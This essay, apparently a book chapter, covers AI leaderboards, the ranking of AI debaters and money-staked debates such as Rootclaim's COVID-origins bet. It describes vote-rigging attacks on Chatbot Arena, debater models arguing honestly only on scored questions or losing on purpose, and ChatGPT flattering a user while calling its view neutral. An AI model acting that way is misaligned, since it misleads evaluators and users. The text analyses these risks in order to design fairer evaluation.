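*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether Arena's voters had changed. It used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had stayed the same. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

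The rise was almost as large after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, so harder questions probably explain little of it. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time. People who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, presumably because they had already used better AI systems elsewhere. The data can't show whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting its flaws.

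Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no upward or downward trend. This is an average across model pairs, so changes in individual pairs could have cancelled out.

The ratings imply that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Voters' standards rose as the models improved, so the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site did not fall. It was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

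Scores that measure approval therefore can't be compared across years without an adjustment. Chen and colleagues propose keeping some unchanged models in the contest and using them to measure how much voters' standards have changed. In a test on 18 models, an adjustment based only on votes on other models reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. Ratings are safer to compare because they come mainly from choices between answers, but a rating of 1,300 still means little across years unless the old and new models have opponents in common.

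A debate forum could show a few old transcripts to each year's audience. If 15% of the audience found neither side convincing in the first year and 23% did in the third, the difference would come from the audience, because the transcripts were the same. The Arena data end in August 2024, so nobody knows whether voters' standards have kept rising at the same rate.

### How few votes can change the order

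Close rankings can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes, or 30 in a million, can change which models rank highest. This can happen even when those votes are honest, because the leading models are so close that their order means little. A forum should show them as tied.

Dishonest votes can also distort rankings. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that it would take roughly a thousand votes on a site without bot protection and other defences. Hiding the models' names helps only if voters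 can't recognise a model from its answers.

Both studies used simulations, and Arena has defences that the studies left out or that it added later. It limits how quickly people can vote and blocks automated visitors. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it also discards votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal, and conversations in which someone tried to make a model reveal its name. Such filters make rigging harder, but organisers have to avoid discarding votes from honest people with unusual opinions, a problem Community Notes shares.

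### Ranking debaters

The simplest ranking for a debate forum would use Arena's formula and count a win whenever the audience sided with a debater. Suppose two models each face the same opponents on questions with known answers, defending the true claim in half of their debates and the false one in the other half. In this invented example, the two rankings disagree:

| | Wins with the true claim | Wins with the false claim | All debates won | Judge accuracy |
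|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Model B | 85% | 25% | 55% | 80% |

Model A would rank first by number of debates won. But the audience reaches the right answer only when a model wins with the true claim or loses with the false one. Model A wins 90% of debates when it defends the true claim and loses 40% when it defends the false one, so the audience's average accuracy is 65%. For Model B, those figures are 85% and 75%, and the average is 80%. A company that wanted its model to rank higher by wins would gain as much from making it better at defending falsehoods as from making it better at defending truths.

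In practice, the two rankings may agree more than this. In their experiment on science-fiction stories, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 AI debaters in which each pair debated both sides. They gave each debater an overall rating and separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were also more accurate when the model had a higher rating.

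In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as advisers became more persuasive, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. A ranking by wins therefore seems much safer when an opponent can reply. The debates also had verified quotations and strict word limits, and the tournament's judge was an AI system, so a public audience might not produce the same pattern.

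*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) provides weaker support. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without a hidden text, debater strength and judge accuracy both varied less. A forum can't assume that the winners of its debates are the most useful to its audience.

A forum could include questions with known answers to measure whether a model helps people judge claims accurately. The organisers shouldn't reveal which questions count toward the accuracy ranking, or a model might argue honestly on those and use whatever tactics win votes on the rest. The questions would also need to cover many subjects, since a model that helps people judge journey times may not help them judge medical claims.

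Ranking by accuracy creates a different problem, because a model that can tell it is defending the false claim can raise its score by losing on purpose. The audience would then reach the right answer without hearing the best case against it, and would be poorly prepared for a more determined opponent. Arena had a similar problem when it began scoring how well models follow users' corrections. Until September 2026, a model got credit for fixing a mistake but none for avoiding it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to score. A forum that gave points for withdrawing false claims would likewise reward debaters for making them.

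Publishing separate ratings for true and false claims, as Khan and colleagues did, would make both problems easier to see. Suppose a model is rated 1,100 when it defends true claims and 1,000 when it defends false ones. By the formula, the audience should reach the right answer in about 64% of debates between two copies of it. If the next version is rated 1,200 on true claims and 1,150 on false ones, it will win more debates against other models, but the audience should be right in only about 57% of debates between two copies. If the rating for false claims drops suddenly, the model could have become worse at lying or stopped trying to, and the organisers would have to read the transcripts to find out which.

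## Debates with money at stake

A bet can give someone a reason to prepare hard for a single debate, while a ranking rewards debaters who keep coming back. If each side deposits money and the winner takes it all, people who privately doubt their claim should hesitate to enter. Rootclaim, a project that publishes probability estimates on disputed questions, argues that when only one side is willing to bet, onlookers can infer that this side is more confident in its evidence and therefore more likely to be right.

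The problem with this argument is that the money goes to whoever convinces the judges. This matters when nobody has the correct answer to check their decision against, as in Rootclaim's own debate on the origin of COVID-19, in which each side staked $100,000.

### The Rootclaim debate

Saar Wilf, Rootclaim's founder, sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal for $169 million in 2008. Rootclaim uses Bayesian reasoning, which starts with the odds of a claim and multiplies them by a factor for each piece of evidence. The factor is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance if it is false. For example, when Rootclaim estimated the odds that Vladimir Putin has cancer, it halved them because about half of cancer patients lose their hair and Putin hadn't.

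Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions, one of which is that the COVID-19 virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, accepted. The stake was a large part of his wealth, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, held the deposits for a fee of $1,000.

The two sides agreed on two judges. Will van Treuren had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was a mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, each with 90 minutes of argument per side and up to three hours of questions. Before each session, the debaters shared slides and answered written questions.

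The first session covered the earliest cases. Miller pointed out that the first five confirmed patients were vendors at the Huanan Seafood Market, which also sold wild animals. Wilf replied that doctors had looked mainly for patients with links to the market and that the virus could have been spreading unnoticed for weeks. Miller answered that the authorities began looking for such links only on 30 December, after the earliest cases. He also argued that infections doubled about every 3.5 days, so an outbreak that began a month earlier would have been about 256 times as large.

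In the second session, Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place. He focused on a stretch of 12 genetic letters that helps the virus infect human airways and is missing from its closest known relatives. The Wuhan laboratory had joined a grant proposal to add such features to bat viruses. Miller replied that the funder had rejected the proposal, which had assigned that work to an American laboratory anyway. He added that virologists would have expected the inserted sequence to work badly, and that the Wuhan laboratory's published lists contained no virus close enough to serve as a starting point.

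The last session was about how much weight each fact deserved. Wilf argued that seafood markets were natural places for an outbreak to take hold, since several later Chinese outbreaks had begun in them without any infected wildlife. Miller said those outbreaks came from contaminated frozen imports.

Both judges separately chose natural origin. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words explaining his decision and van Treuren wrote 10,000. They put the odds against a laboratory leak at roughly 1,300 to 1 and 300 to 1, respectively, but neither relied mainly on the calculation. Van Treuren had also weighed the evidence intuitively and was relieved to get the same answer. Alexander thought Miller won because his evidence, unlike Wilf's, held up under questioning.

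The verdict has some outside support. A group of experienced forecasters put natural origin at 75%, and a survey of 168 scientists also favoured it. However, the forecasters had named the debate as one of their most interesting sources, so their estimate wasn't fully independent. Alexander moved from about 50% to 90%. These are all expert or informed opinions, so they can't confirm that the judges were right the way an answer key could.

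### The loser's complaint

Wilf argued that the format had rewarded extreme numbers. Miller had put the chance that a leaked virus would first appear at the market at 1 in 10,000, because about one in 10,000 of Wuhan's residents worked there. Wilf thought such figures were rarely justified, since the reasoning behind them might be wrong. In his example, a DNA profile matches only one person in a billion, but an innocent suspect's chance of matching is much higher because laboratories make mistakes and people plant evidence.

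Rootclaim had therefore kept its own factors small. It counted the genetic insertion as 20 to 1 evidence for a leak, although Wilf said he could have argued for a million to 1. Allowing for its own mistakes in this way puts a side at a disadvantage if its opponent doesn't do the same. If a judge used only the insertion and Miller's 10,000 to 1 evidence for natural origin, Wilf's factor of 20 would leave natural origin favoured by 500 to 1, while a factor of a million would leave a leak favoured by 100 to 1.

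Averaging the two sides' estimates doesn't solve the problem. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that judges who couldn't decide between the two sides had used "some average of the two". Wilf thought the market cases were negligible evidence, which means a factor of about 1. Because factors multiply, the midpoint between 1 and 10,000 is 100, which is still strong evidence for Miller's side.

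He is right about the arithmetic, but the arithmetic may not explain the verdict. Stansifer doubted that a Bayesian calculation was appropriate, but included one because he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren thought such calculations "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to choose the evidence and assign numbers to it.

Miller's most extreme figure, odds of more than 10²⁵ to 1 against a lab leak, was a joke. He presented it on a slide that multiplied about 20 separate improbabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* explains that he was mocking Wilf's earlier mention of odds of 700 million to 1 in favour of a leak, which Wilf had used to show what happens without an allowance for human error. Alexander apologised for having presented Miller's slide as a serious estimate.

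It is also hard to say how cautious a debater should be. Someone who lists 100 reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow, and gives each a 1% chance, will conclude that it has only a 37% chance of rising. Alexander partly followed Wilf's advice and cut his factor for the market from 10,000 to 500. His calculation still gave natural origin a probability of about 95%.

Wilf (2024), in *COVID origins debate*, replied that Alexander's conclusion depended entirely on the weight he gave the market cases. Rootclaim calculated that if he had given them no weight, his other numbers would have made a lab leak 94% likely. So two people could agree on nearly all the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions. An argument map drawn up before the first session might have shown this, and the debaters could then have spent most of their 15 hours on the market cases.

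Wilf also complained that Miller was an extraordinary debater. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world. Miller's knowledge might be a good reason to believe him, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of the result came from the evidence rather than his skill. A second debate with different speakers could have helped. Wilf offered Miller a rematch, but Miller declined.

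### A $3.3 million debate and a chatbot's opinion

Rootclaim still takes bets, but its debates now begin with a month of written exchanges. The challenger's first reply can usually be up to 10,000 words, and each later turn allows 30% fewer, so neither side can overwhelm the other with text. The judges comment between turns so the debaters can correct misunderstandings before the verdict. Each side is responsible for checking the other's sources, and the judges don't open them. A live debate follows, in which neither side may introduce new evidence without permission. Under these rules, quick recall matters less than it did in 2024.

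Wilf's next major opponent was Steve Kirsch, an entrepreneur who campaigns against vaccines. Kirsch argued that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than they had saved. The scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against him, since the vaccines saved millions of lives. In *The $3.3M debate*, Kirsch (2025) relied on a method he had invented for comparing deaths in Czech records.

Before the judges ruled, Kirsch asked ChatGPT to confirm that smart judges would rule against Wilf and that Wilf's only hope was to confuse them. ChatGPT agreed, presented this as a neutral observer's view, and offered to help write Kirsch's closing argument.

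The rest of the exchange gives good reasons to distrust that opinion. ChatGPT accepted that Kirsch's program had subtracted the same people twice. Correcting the error changed one of his results from apparent harm (a ratio of 1.116) to apparent benefit (0.890). ChatGPT also accepted that the method couldn't isolate deaths caused by vaccines, which Kirsch needed to show. Yet it kept concluding that he had won. Suttle and Lillis found the same tendency to side with the user in their AI judges. A fairer test would give a fresh copy of the model both sides' documents without names and ask a question that doesn't suggest an answer.

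The bet seems to have done some good. By Kirsch's own account, Wilf's objections included a real programming error, which Kirsch then fixed. With so much money at stake, Wilf had a strong reason to check the code line by line. But Kirsch took Wilf's failure to find a fault he considered fatal as proof that his method worked.

### What a winner-takes-all stake pays for

Miller's own estimate of his chances shows what the stake rewarded. He expected a smart, unbiased judge to choose natural origin with a probability of about 80%. If the judges' votes were independent, he had a 64% chance of winning both and a 4% chance of losing both. Under Rootclaim's present rules, the two sides split the money if the judges disagree. Miller would then gain $60,000 on average, before expenses:

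0.64 × $100,000 − 0.04 × $100,000 = $60,000.

The risk was probably higher than 4%, because both judges watched the same debate. Miller most feared being too anxious to perform well, which could have lost him both votes.

His average gain doesn't depend on what he believes about the virus. A debater who thought natural origin only 30% likely, but had the same 80% chance of convincing each judge, would also gain $60,000 on average. A stake can discourage people who expect to lose the debate, but it does much less to deter those who doubt their claim and still expect to win.

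The size of the stake is also a poor measure of confidence, since $100,000 meant far more to Miller than to Wilf. People may also refuse a challenge for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Offit (2025), a vaccine expert, writes in *Viewpoint* that Kirsch offered him $1 million to debate vaccine safety. He refused because he thought nothing either of them said would matter. He would have been paid for agreeing to take part, so he probably did not refuse because he doubted vaccines.

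Smaller prizes also reward persuasion. The University of Virginia's *The Jefferson Society crowns winners of the first Martin Skeptical Debate* describes a contest in which two students won $4,000 for the most convincing case. They argued that AI will significantly increase biological risk within five years. Events may eventually show whether they were right, but the prize was awarded years earlier.

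#### Paying for honest probabilities

A forum could instead ask each debater how likely the claim is and pay them for accuracy once the answer is known. The Brier score works well as a penalty. It is the squared difference between confidence and result, and Rahman and colleagues calculated it for their judges.

Suppose the model defending the bus lane estimates a 70% chance that the complete records will show shorter journeys. It can expect these penalties:

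| Probability it reports | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Honesty gives the lowest average penalty whatever the debater believes. If p is the probability a debater believes and r is the one it reports, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The debater's report doesn't affect the first part. The second part is zero only when r equals p, so any exaggeration costs something.

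A large prize for winning could easily outweigh the money a model loses by overstating its confidence. Suppose the forum pays £100 multiplied by one minus the squared error of the reported probability. A model that is 70% confident then earns £79 on average if it reports 70%, and £70 if it reports 100%. If the winner of the audience vote also receives £1,000, and claiming certainty in public raises the model's chance of winning by one percentage point, the model gains £10 on average and loses only £9. The forum should therefore keep the reported probabilities secret until after the vote, so that a debater can argue its assigned side as strongly as the rules allow and still report its doubts honestly.

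If a debater is a language model, the money would go to the company that built it, so the payment would affect the model only if the company used the scores in training. The scheme also needs a correct answer to score the probabilities against. If a forum used the judges' verdict instead, it would be paying debaters to predict the judges.

### Letting events decide

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays £1 if the bus company's complete records show an average journey of less than 21 minutes. Someone who thinks this is 80% likely can buy the contract at 70p and expect a profit of 10p. Buying pushes the price up, so the price serves as a rough estimate of the probability. Traders can profit without persuading anybody if their estimates are more accurate than the price.

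The event that settles a bet determines what the market measures. Manifold, a prediction-market site, had one market on who would win the Rootclaim debate and another on whether the virus had leaked. The first began at about 70% for Wilf's side and moved strongly toward Miller as the videos came out. The second fell only from about 70% to 60%. As Astral Codex Ten points out, traders in the second market may have thought Miller was the better debater but wrong, or may not have watched the debate. They also had little reason to correct a bad price, because no event seemed likely to settle the question.

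AI systems can also make forecasts for such markets. In October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, had a Brier score of 0.101 after an adjustment for difficulty. A group of people with excellent forecasting records did better, with a score of 0.081 (lower is better). Models have improved a lot since, so the old gap is little evidence of whether people or models forecast better now. A forum could publish an AI forecast beside each debate and keep a record of the forecasts' accuracy.

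A bet may need a judge even when everyone can see what happened. In 2025, traders on the site Polymarket exchanged more than $200 million over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he wore a dark jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit, and many news outlets called the outfit a suit. Traders agreed on what he wore but disagreed about whether it counted as a suit. The market still settled as "no" after a vote by holders of a particular digital token.

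A market on the bus lane could have a similar problem if a strike stopped the buses for a month. The organisers would need to say in advance which records count, who reads them and whether bets are refunded if the records are incomplete.

### When no event will settle it

#### Appointed experts

A question like the origin of COVID-19 has no agreed answer, so a panel of experts usually decides who wins the debate. Suitable experts can be hard to find. Wilf and Kirsch spent more than a year choosing judges for their debate. Rootclaim also offers a procedure in which a consulting company picks the candidates and each side may reject one.

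Debates with money at stake work best when many well-informed people are still undecided. Alexander notes that in a debate on whether the Earth is flat, any competent judge would already have an opinion, and the flat-Earth side would object to that judge. An undecided judge would be too strange to trust. Large stakes helped in the COVID-19 debate because paying each judge $5,000 seemed a small expense next to the $100,000 each side could lose.

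#### Tests agreed in advance

People who disagree about a claim can sometimes agree on how to test it. The magician James Randi offered $1 million to anyone who could demonstrate paranormal powers in a laboratory. Challengers didn't have to risk any money, since a fair test would stop them from winning by luck or eloquence. Rootclaim says it would like to copy this arrangement but can't, because no laboratory test would settle the questions it studies.

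The person offering the prize shouldn't decide whether someone has won it. The Institute for Historical Review, a Holocaust denial group, offered $50,000 for proof that the Holocaust happened. An Auschwitz survivor who had seen his family led to the gas chambers came forward. The group refused to accept his evidence, and he had to sue to win.

People can also test a method when nobody can check its conclusions. Alexander suggested that Wilf train five people to use Rootclaim's method and have them analyse the same question separately. Very different answers would show that the method was unreliable, though similar ones wouldn't prove it right. A similar comparison from the COVID-19 debate had already been discouraging, with six people's analyses differing by a factor of more than 10²³. Even the four people who weren't debating differed by a factor of at least 50. Astral Codex Ten reports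 that Wilf doubted the proposed test would convince many people, though he had no better idea.

#### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together, often with a neutral colleague to keep the process fair. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the idea, used it to settle a dispute of his own. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people's everyday happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that happiness kept rising well beyond that.

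Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as the neutral party. In 2023, they reported that both findings were partly right. Among the least happy people, happiness stopped rising at an income of about $100,000, while for most others it kept rising. The questions in Kahneman's earlier study detected unhappiness well but distinguished poorly between happy people, so a pattern in one group had looked like a general rule.

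In a debate, the audience would have had to choose between the two findings, and either choice would have been wrong. The collaboration succeeded partly because both men cared more about explaining the conflict than winning, and partly because suitable data already existed. Kirsch and Wilf had the same Czech records but still couldn't agree on how to interpret them.

The shopkeeper and the model could try something similar. They might pick a nearby street where the company closed stops but built no lane, and agree that if journeys got faster there too, the closures probably explain part of the improvement. They would have to choose the street before either saw its figures.

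### What each method costs

Settling the COVID-19 dispute cost less than the two $100,000 deposits, because most of that money passed from one person to another. The judges and Alexander received $11,000 between them, and the debaters and their helpers worked without pay.

| Method | Main cost for one claim | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|
| Rootclaim debate, 2024 | $11,000 in fees and about 200 hours of judges' time | People able to risk $100,000 |
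| Rootclaim's present terms | Judges' fees and other expenses, taken from the stakes | People able to risk $100,000, or as little as $10,000 if they already debate the issue publicly; groups may share the stake |
| Brier score | Small payments and the cost of finding the answer | Anyone the forum invites |
| Prediction market | Running the market and settling disputes | Anyone with a little money, where the law allows it |
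| Test agreed in advance | The test, plus any prize | Anyone, if challengers need no stake |
| Adversarial collaboration | Often months of skilled work, and more if it needs new data | Experts with a willing opponent |

Judging 1,000 claims at 200 hours each would take 100 people about a year of full-time work. A forum could do this only for a few important disputes that no record or future event will settle. For the bus-lane claim, waiting for the complete records would take much less work.

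People who aren't rich can make large bets by sharing the stake. A hundred residents could raise $10,000 by putting in $100 each. But if a shopkeeper debating a bus company had to match its deposit, the shopkeeper might risk a year's profit while the company risked a minor expense. The forum could avoid this by requiring no deposits, paying both sides the same fee to prepare, and adding a bonus based on the accuracy of the probabilities each side submits in secret.
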